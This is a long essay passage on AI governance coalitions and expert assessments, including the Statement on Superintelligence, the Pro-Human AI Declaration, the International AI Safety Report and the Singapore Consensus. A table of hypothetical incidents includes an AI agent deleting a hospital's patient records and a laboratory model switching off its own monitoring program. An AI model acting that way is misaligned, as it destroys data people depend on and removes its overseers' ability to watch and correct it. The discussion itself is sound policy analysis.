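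Whether experts influenced policy is also a separate question from whether the policy was good. The people at Asilomar got rules that they later relaxed as unnecessarily strict. Drexler failed to persuade regulators, but if his machines were decades away, the regulators used their time well by studying dust instead. The ban on funding dangerous virus research is an even clearer example, because its value depends almost entirely on whose risk estimate is right. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, stopping one laboratory's work saves at least 2,000 lives a year on average. If Fouchier is right, it saves practically none, and delaying a single vaccine would make the ban a mistake.

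## Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier disagreed by a factor of millions about the danger of the same flu experiments, but both could have supported a rule that laboratories must report every accident. Lipsitch would have expected the reports to show how often accidents happen, and Fouchier would have expected them to show that his precautions worked. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a concrete measure without agreeing on why it is right.

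Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s, partly to explain how judges with incompatible philosophies decide cases together. Legislators can also support the same law for different reasons. One may want to protect a rare frog because she believes God made it, and another because its skin might yield a drug. In 2021, Stix and Maas proposed that AI experts use the method too, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of it.

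### When such an agreement fits

Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons when a disagreement looks intractable and the people involved share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement may be intractable because no answer is in sight or because nobody has time to argue it through. The dispute over extinction seems to qualify, since the forecasters who argued about it for weeks in 2023 hardly changed their views. Urgency is harder to establish, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume it and that others might not. Someone who expects AI to change society over several decades could reasonably prefer to keep arguing.

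Stix and Maas suggest four areas where people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI could work together: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation, and limits on systems that covertly steer what people see and believe. The two groups had already campaigned together on military AI for years. Their reasons differ most on covert steering. An ethics researcher may want limits because companies profit from watching and nudging people now, while a safety researcher may fear that one generation could use such tools to make its own values permanent. Both can support the limits without sharing a forecast of AI progress. Stix and Maas count this as a practical advantage, because a rule that doesn't depend on how fast AI advances is less likely to become obsolete.

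They also admit three weaknesses. Because the parties never examine why they agree, they can't tell when they will stop agreeing, and a change in the technology may split them. An early deal can also cut off a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And careless negotiators may end the debate over principles without getting a policy, by settling on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development" that everyone can endorse because it requires nothing in particular.

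That last danger is a reason to distinguish Sunstein's idea from the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, which Stix and Maas describe as broadly similar. Rawls argued that people with different religions and moralities could share one political system because each could reach the same principles of justice from their own doctrine, and so support them sincerely and permanently. In Sunstein's kind of agreement, people accept a particular result but may share no principle. On AI, an overlapping consensus might be that developers owe the public honesty, whereas an incompletely theorized agreement might be that they must file a certain form within ten days.

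### One reporting law, two kinds of incident

Suppose Nadia studies discrimination by hiring software and Viktor worries that people will lose control of frontier models. Both want a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents to a public agency within ten days. Nadia wants evidence that rejected applicants could use in court, while Viktor wants early warnings like those aviation investigators get from near misses. They can both support the law without agreeing about the risk of extinction, and it would give the government more information whichever of them is right.

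Nadia and Viktor start to disagree when someone has to define an incident. Nadia counts harm to people, even if the software does what its makers intended, while Viktor counts a loss of control, even if it hurts nobody.

| Event | Nadia | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent told to free up storage deletes a hospital's patient records | Report | Report |
| Hiring software rejects 60% of qualified women and 50% of equally qualified men | Report | Don't report |
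| A model in a company's laboratory switches off the program monitoring it, and engineers notice at once | Don't report | Report |

The hiring software shows why better wording won't be enough. If 10,000 qualified women apply, it rejects 1,000 more of them than it would if it treated them like the men. No single rejection looks like an incident, because the software also rejects half the men. The pattern appears only in the totals, which the employers have and the developer may not. Nadia therefore needs regular statistics from employers, while Viktor needs developers to report single events promptly, including some that happen before a model has any users. Viktor may also want the agency to keep secret any details that would help a hacker, while Nadia wants applicants to be able to read the reports.

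Nadia and Viktor could limit the law to events that both would report, but it would then cover the deleted hospital records and miss most of what each cares about. Or they could include everything that either would report, and risk sending the agency more than it can handle. Suppose 900 reports of Nadia's kind and 100 of Viktor's arrive in a year, and the agency has enough staff to investigate 200. If it divides its investigations in proportion, it will look into 180 of hers and 20 of his, and Viktor will object that any of his other 80 could have been the warning that mattered. They would then be arguing again about whose harms come first, this time over how to assign the agency's staff.

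### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a 30-word statement whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The pause letter had asked for a specific policy on a fixed timetable, and the extinction statement had only asserted a risk. The new statement combined elements of both, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

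Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the statement alongside Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names soon after the launch (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*), and a listing by the institute apparently put the total at 134,015 by the following spring.

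The economist Daron Acemoglu's signature is more informative than the total number of signatures because he is one of the skeptics who, by Fisher and Severini's reasoning, should have found such a statement hard to sign. He may have reasoned that banning something that never arrives would do no harm. Mowshowitz similarly told critics who thought superintelligence was far off that a sensible version of the ban would barely affect development for the next few years. This argument was more reassuring in October 2025 than a year later, when Amodei believed AI was already speeding up its own development.

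Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same sentence as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought the idea of a ban was "nebulous". He explained why in a debate with Tegmark, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A ban needs a legal definition of what it forbids, and Ball expected any definition to cover systems he would welcome, such as one that largely solves mathematics and accelerates AI research without threatening anybody. He also argued that researchers can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. In his view, governments would therefore have to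 let one approved group do the forbidden work, giving that group a dangerous monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers do. To get approval for a very powerful system, it would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed. Ball still disliked it, because he expected threatened industries to use the regulator to block useful AI. But Tegmark, the statement's chief promoter, was now defending a measure that some opponents of a ban might accept and some signatories might not. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had signed, didn't love the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI but thought he might "hold my nose and go for it".

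The safety clause also drew an objection. Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying he would have kept quiet if the statement had only said never to build superintelligence. The condition about proving safety worried him because he didn't see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

Defenders answered that the details could come later. Scott Alexander thought people could usefully declare a shared goal before they had a plan for reaching it. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, which is true because inspectors can check a worker's age, while there is no accepted test for superintelligence.

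The institute also published a poll and overstated what it showed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or want only light rules, so the 64% is the better guide to public opinion.

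### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Three months after the Statement, the institute tried to reach a much broader agreement. In late January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The meeting's page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), lists participants from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Mormon church, MIRI and PauseAI US. It also lists an adviser from Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group that thinks the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety are counterproductive for both.

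The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice", made because she had watched companies dominate other meetings through their size and money. The institute had included industry in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed its principles for AI research. Leaving the companies out probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that nobody at the meeting could stop a training run. The participants in New Orleans could only ask governments to restrain the companies, whereas the biologists at Asilomar could restrain their own research.

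On 4 March the institute published the resulting 33 principles, grouped under five themes. At least 94% of the attendees approved each principle. That level of agreement is remarkable for such a mixed group, although the institute had picked the attendees. Signatories commit only to "the spirit" of the principles.

Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among the supporters. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed, as did Bannon, Bengio and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, also signed, giving the ethics camp at least one well-known representative. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had 908 individual and 313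 organisational signatories by 5 December 2026. The individuals included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI business, so the industry was no longer entirely absent. The number of organisations overstates the support, since the published list includes a sports photography website and repeats several names.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, gave its own reasons for signing. It wants work to be central to AI policy, refuses to treat AI adoption as inevitable, and insists that AI has limits and can't replace workers' knowledge and experience. The Future of Life Institute worries largely because it thinks AI may soon outgrow such limits. Yet both can want companies to be liable for the harm their systems do, which makes the union body's signature a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's own list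 of demands starts with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining, which some of the conservative signatories would probably not have signed.

### Sorting the 33 principles

Stix and Maas's warning about vague principles suggests testing whether an official could draft a rule from a principle, and tell whether a company had broken it, without first settling what the principle means. The table uses this test to sort the list published in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with an example of each kind. Someone else might sort a few of the entries differently.

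| Theme | Concrete measures | Measures that lack a key definition or mechanism | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 3 (an off switch) | 2 (no superintelligence until it is safe) | 2 (humanity must remain in control) |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 1 (no bailouts or exemptions for AI companies) | 0 | 5 (broadly shared prosperity) |
| Protecting the human experience | 3 (labels on AI-generated content) | 2 (no exploiting children's attachment) | 2 (defending family bonds) |
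| Human agency and liberty | 2 (a right to delete personal data) | 1 (no exploiting data about emotions) | 3 (not enfeebling users) |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 4 (criminal penalties for some executives) | 2 (independent safety standards) | 1 (no undue influence over rules) |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 13 |

The concrete measures mostly concern what a company owes its users and the public. Five of the six principles about concentrated power are only aims, probably because the coalition's left and right would want different policies. A union leader and a conservative may both want to share AI's benefits broadly, but the union leader may mean higher taxes on companies and the conservative may mean cheaper products. Project Liberty Institute, a signatory, said the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

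The principle closest to incident reporting, "Failure Transparency", is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. Nadia and Viktor could both sign that without settling any of their argument, because it doesn't oblige anyone to file a report and it covers only harm, with no mention of near misses.

The institute also tested the principles on the public. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Given two visions, 80% preferred the one that kept humans in charge, protected children and privacy, and held companies accountable, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Most Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the winning option combined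 several attractive promises and mentioned no drawbacks. The poll also found that 69% favoured a ban on superintelligence, but a question that weighed the ban against a delayed cancer treatment would be a harder test of that support.

The poll also doesn't show that voters share the safety camp's main fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the public worried less about existential risk than about job losses and AI's effect on human relationships, and that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

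### Allies who mean different things

In *Conflationary Alliances*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the title phrase for coalitions that depend on an ambiguous word. He describes people with different notions of justice who join forces because they all agree that something called justice is good. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" can have the same effect. Members of such an alliance have a reason not to ask one another what they mean, because clear answers might break it up. Critch thinks strategies based on overlapping consensus tend to produce such alliances, though they don't have to.

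"Superintelligence" seems to have worked this way in October 2025. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, explaining why he signed, objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said this was what the big companies meant by superintelligence. Bengio meant machines that could surpass people and do harm through misalignment or misuse. Even the institute used two definitions: AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the statement's preamble, but on "most" in Hardin's press release. A system could meet the looser definition long before the stricter one, and legislators would have to choose between them.

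Some safety advocates also worry that a coalition that talks mostly about children and chatbots may not help politicians understand the danger. They believe that politicians who don't understand the danger won't adopt the drastic policies they want, such as an international halt.

The usual reply is that allies need to agree only on the measure. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a forum post by Ishual and others, makes a version of this case to alignment researchers who agreed with a related statement but wouldn't sign it. It argues that a sentence short enough for the public will always contain a word that somebody finds ambiguous, and that changing it means going back to everyone who has already signed. The statement is meant to let people know that many experts want a ban, and signatories can publish their caveats elsewhere. The writers accept that nobody should sign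 a sentence that misrepresents their view.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, gives a more political reason. She says her union alone could put only limited pressure on legislators over child safety, but that legislators would start to get nervous if other unions, religious groups and some allies from the other party joined it.

The reply holds for measures that people can recognise without knowing the reasons for them. Anyone can check whether a video has a label, and when the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, every senator could tell whether the clause was still in the bill. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, a coalition against a single company, did not face this difficulty because they proposed no measure. But the reply fails when the measure itself contains the ambiguous word, as it did with "incident" for Nadia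 and Viktor.

A coalition can find out whether its members agree on a measure by giving them a test case. Suppose independent experts agree that a superintelligent system is safe, but most voters still oppose building it. Under the text of the October statement, a company could not build the system without public buy-in. Russell said the statement only requires adequate safety measures, in which case the company could proceed. Signatories who give different answers share a worry and perhaps a direction, but they haven't yet agreed on a measure. Critch relies on an ambiguous word only if he is willing to tell everyone that they may mean different things by it.

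### What the two texts led to

Neither text had become federal law by early December 2026. The closest attempt was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced eleven months after the Statement. The Statement may have helped make such a bill respectable, but the only evidence for that here is that it came first, and Sanders had plenty of other reasons to distrust AI companies. Complaints about the bill's list of precursors supported Ball's warning that a legal definition would cover too much.

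No head of a leading American AI developer endorsed the Statement at its launch. Yet the rising ceiling that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 resembles the Statement's safety condition, though they left out its other condition, strong public buy-in. Nothing suggests they took the idea from the Statement.

The Declaration's supporters have done more organising than legislating. Humans First, a signatory organisation, hosts small local meetings. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes one where about 75 New Yorkers, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, discussed the wealth and power behind AI. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, but it launched that campaign in February, before publishing the Declaration.

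A Florida form for reporting harms from AI may turn out to be more useful than any of this. On 9 March 2026 the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had directed state agencies to work with it on the statewide form, which is aimed at dangerous companion apps. The announcement came five days after the Declaration, so the two sides had probably been talking for some time. An institute that fears human extinction and a governor who wants to protect families from chatbots could both support the form. It is closer to Nadia's definition of an incident than to Viktor's, and would presumably not cover a laboratory model that switched off its own monitor. California's SB 53, which requires reports of critical incidents and grew out of fears of catastrophe, is closer to Viktor's definition.

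## Joint assessments and structured disagreement

Governments that collect reports of AI incidents still need experts to interpret them, and the experts will often disagree. Some experts have tried to make their disagreement more useful by writing joint assessments that state what they all accept, where they differ and why. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers.

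### How the International AI Safety Report gets written

Governments called for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and the UK government (2025) has promised to run the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host.

Bengio has the last word on the scope, the writers and the wording, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The writers must state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they don't, and make no policy recommendations. They work in roughly five steps:

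1. Each participating country nominates one member of an advisory panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil-society groups comment on a combined draft.
4. The writers make the changes they think appropriate, and Bengio settles whatever the panel can't.
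5. Panel members who still object to the near-final text can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

In the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded companies from contributing to that edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited them to submit evidence for the next one because they do much of the research on AI risks.

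The interim edition has an appendix of differing views, with notes from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He thought the tone was so negative that readers might expect a bleak future whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments a significant omission. Technical optimists would probably share his first complaint and ethics researchers his second, so readers learn more from his two short notes than from a sentence worded to satisfy everyone. The contents pages of the two later editions list no such appendix, and readers can't easily tell whether members had no objections or settled them privately.

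### Disagreement in the body of the report

Bengio and his contributors concluded in the interim edition that there was "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are", referring to dangers such as mass unemployment and loss of control. They attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and how well that will work. These are mostly forecasts and causal claims, the same kinds of premise that divided the podcast guests.

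The treatment of fairness shows how a joint assessment can make a dispute useful to regulators. Some mathematical results suggest that an AI system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Some researchers reply that developers could satisfy several definitions much better than they do, often without losing much accuracy. A regulator who reads both arguments can require developers to make their systems fairer without requiring them to meet every definition.

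*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement among economists about whether new jobs will make up for the ones AI eliminates. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A minister could start helping early-career writers before economists settle the larger question.

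The 2026 edition uses four OECD scenarios for the pace of AI progress, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Separate scenarios show disagreement that an average would hide. If half the experts expect AI to stall and half expect it to accelerate, the average is a prediction of moderate progress, which none of them expects. The edition also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried forecasters.

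Phrases such as "some experts think" are less helpful, because readers can't tell from them how many experts hold a view or how good their evidence is. Bengio acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, when he said that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research was.

### Whether it neglects bias

Roytburg and Miller accused the January 2025 edition of neglecting bias. One simple check is to use the contents pages to count how many pages each risk gets. The counts below cover only the sections that describe each risk.

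| | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Pages on bias | About 2 | About 8 | No section |
| Pages on loss of control | About 3 | About 10 | About 8 |
| Sections on privacy, copyright and the environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companies among the reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States on the panel | Yes | Yes | No |

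The charge doesn't fit the edition that Roytburg and Miller criticised. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave bias nearly as much space as loss of control, and the environment slightly more than either. The interim edition also had a separate section on technical ways to make AI fairer, and it warned that removing toxic text from training data can make a model more biased.

The charge fits the 2026 edition much better. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they narrowed the scope and no longer address bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright as the previous edition did. They wanted to focus on risks from the most capable systems, where there is the least evidence, and to complement broader efforts such as a new UN panel. They still cover some present harms, including job losses, sexual images made without consent, and loneliness among users of AI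 companions.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but the UN panel didn't publish anything until five months later. An official who reads only the safety report will also now find that it mainly covers the safety camp's questions. Its contributors are a more mixed group, but someone still has to decide which questions they write about. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", was one of the two lead writers. Kasirzadeh, Kapoor and Stix were in the writing group, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers.

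### Late evidence and missing governments

Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. In an added note, he told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts assessed its risks.

The team published two shorter updates before the 2026 edition, which came out in February and covers evidence up to December 2025. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Seven months later, Amodei warned about swarms of AI agents. Both statements may be right, since he feared a more capable swarm than any that existed. But an official who relied on the February edition in September would not have known about the incident that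 alarmed Amodei.

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two editions but not the third. Bengio has said that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to support the final version. Because the United States has more power over most frontier companies than any country on the panel, its absence affects how the science is used, though not the quality of the science.

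Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Researchers do use the findings; *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites the report alongside the UN panel's work. Evidence that the report changed a government's decision is harder to find. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio told Transformer that the ball was "in policymakers' hands" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

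### Climate science's procedure and the UN panel

*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's research institute, Mila, says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the safety report. The IPCC gives governments far more control. They nominate authors, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that it still matches the underlying science. A government that has approved every line can't easily disown the summary, but a single determined delegation can delay or weaken a sentence. A full set of reports takes five to seven years. Bengio can overrule any government's nominee, so his team can publish every year, but governments have less reason to feel bound by the result. IPCC authors also use a fixed scale for uncertainty, on which "likely" means a probability of at least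 66%. Readers of the AI report would learn more from a scale like that than from the phrase "some experts think".

When the UN was planning its AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final text but be able to approve or amend it by a two-thirds majority, with notes recording dissenting opinions. On a council of 30, 20 members could approve a text that any one member could block under a strict consensus rule. However, people may see a scientific finding adopted by 20 votes to ten as a political bargain.

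The General Assembly established the UN panel in 2025. According to UN News (2026), its 40 members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific rather than regulatory role. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They presented the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

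The UN panel has a broader scope, covering AI's benefits and social effects as well as its risks, and is scheduled to report to all 193 member states. It also gives Guterres a better source than the one-sentence statement he treated as the view of all experts in 2023. At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that AI may widen inequality where institutions and skills are weak. He called such realities "impossible to set aside" now that they were on the record (quoted on the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page), although experience with climate assessments suggests that governments can disregard much of what such reports document.

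Because Bengio leads both assessments, the two teams are less likely to duplicate work but more likely to share his blind spots. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, who co-led a session in Geneva, complains that the safety report and similar efforts have been "largely moving in isolation". That seems exaggerated, since many people work on more than one of them. Keeping up with the meetings may be a bigger problem for officials. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a G7 summit, the Geneva dialogue and two other UN-linked gatherings within about six weeks, with China about to host more.

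### The Singapore Consensus

Countries and companies that compete to build AI may still agree on what researchers should study. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to look for such agreement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planning committee, including Bengio, Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, combined the International AI Safety Report with other research agendas into a draft. The participants then commented on it over several rounds, in writing and in person. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and MIRI, but contributed as individuals.

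They agreed on three kinds of research: measuring the risks of AI systems, building systems that do what their designers specify, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information. AI companies could similarly agree on which test results should count as a warning.

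The participants left out research on AI policy, so they took no position on pauses, licences or liability. They described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. Leaving policy out probably made the agreement possible, because MIRI and OpenAI can both want a better test for dangerous capabilities while disagreeing about what should happen to a model that fails it.

A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because preventive measures had not stopped a growing number of incidents. They also published ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving each agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Their priorities now cover AI-made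 sexual abuse material and harm to users' mental health, which brings the agenda closer to the concerns of people outside the safety camp.

Policy research was out of scope, although the participants' findings made excluding it harder to justify. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. If they are right, more technical research will leave much of the problem unsolved.

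The agreement is also a weak guide to spending. Both editions have 13 numbered sections, and neither ranks them. Participants can easily accept another topic on the list, but a ranking would imply that some of their work mattered less. The 2026 edition identifies the most urgent research for seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to child safety, but it doesn't help a funder who can afford only two of them decide which two to fund.

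Song and colleagues avoided arguments over terminology by defining words such as "control" and "alignment" for their own document only. Brad Smith of Microsoft argues that AI disputes often arise because people haven't agreed on what the problem is (Digital Watch, *Why science matters in global AI governance*). But definitions accounted for only about 4% of the root disagreements over existential risk in the podcast study, so clearer terms save time but don't settle much.

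Agreeing on research also does not make people trust each other. Dan Hendrycks, Rumman Chowdhury and two Anthropic researchers all contributed to the 2026 edition. Six months later, Hendrycks's centre published the MisAnthropic Statement, and Chowdhury signed it.

### What two opposed teams could both sign

The large assessments combine many people's views without requiring them to confront their strongest opponents. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams did so, first at the workshop in July 2025 and then in writing. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist on neither team, drafted their statement of common ground from conversations with both. According to Asterisk's note on the text, the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They agreed on 11 points.

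| Point of agreement | Policy that follows, or difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | The AI 2027 team thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | They disagree about whether it will come |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | They disagree about how much the scores mean |
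| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to last much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The AI 2027 team expects it to matter far more |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Fund research, treat every system as possibly misaligned, and limit its power |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Keep current AI from running data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions |
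| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting help | Require independent audits during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers |
| 9. Governments must understand the industry | Hire technical experts, test models and coordinate defences |
| 10. Spreading AI through the economy is generally good | Encourage useful adoption without forcing AI into everything |
| 11. Secret, very rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Make companies' capabilities, safety methods and incidents public quickly |

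The policies would give governments more information and better judgement, but they don't specify who would have the power to stop a company from releasing a model. The call for independent audits still goes further than California's SB 53, which requires none. A legislator who wanted to strengthen that law could point out that people with opposite expectations of AI support audits, though there is no sign yet that any legislator has done so.

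The agreement on the seventh point covers today's systems and may not last. The AI 2027 team thinks it could make sense to give AI important responsibilities once researchers have rigorously shown that it is safe, and the agreement will need renegotiating if they do.

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI's new results in mathematics during 2026 appear to have overtaken this forecast. Because both had underestimated the technology, an official who treated their agreement as a safe minimum would have had no warning from either side.

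The statement also omits what evidence would change either team's mind, which the forecasters in 2023 had at least tried to specify. The two teams have promised to develop measures that would show which team's view of the future is proving right. If they succeed, those measures could be more valuable than the 11 points, because governments could decide in advance what to do when a measure crosses a threshold.

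Both teams were willing to negotiate, and neither spoke for the ethics camp, the companies or those who want AI development to stop. Writing a common position on other people's behalf is easier than negotiating one with them, but less informative. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that any good future requires people to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival powers to maintain enough stability to make that possible. Most experts could probably accept this, but they would have to sign it to show that they do.

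### Shared venues and joint declarations

Opponents may find it easier to write together if they already meet regularly. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both the safety and ethics camps, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Stuart Russell is its president. Such a conference mainly helps researchers get to know each other, which may later lead to joint work. Attending the same events isn't enough, though, since the two camps already go to the same general machine-learning conferences without becoming close colleagues.

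The association could improve on that by giving every paper one reviewer from each camp. To find out whether the conference works, someone could count the new collaborations between safety and ethics researchers who attended, and compare them with those of similar researchers who didn't.

Joint declarations are quicker to produce. On 22 September 2024, after a meeting at the United Nations, 21 researchers and policy experts signed the *Manhattan Declaration* (2024), which called for an inclusive, global scientific understanding of AI. Bengio sponsored it with Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official who is closer to the ethics camp. It contains ten principles, according to Mila. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* reports that they include cooperation among people with diverse perspectives, transparent research and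 responsible development, and that people from Alibaba and IBM also signed. Hardly anyone opposes such principles, so they are of little use to officials. The declaration may not have brought its sponsors together either, because Nelson was already a senior adviser to Bengio's report.

Nelson and Bengio also signed a more pointed statement with Russell, Ressa, the ethics researcher Kate Crawford and The Elders, a group of former national leaders. The signatories listed discrimination, surveillance and data centres' use of water alongside biological and nuclear dangers. They said the idea of AI safety had to expand to include AI's social, political and economic effects. Bengio's own safety report narrowed in 2026 and now gives discrimination and surveillance less attention. He can reconcile the two positions if the UN panel that he and Ressa chair covers those subjects adequately.
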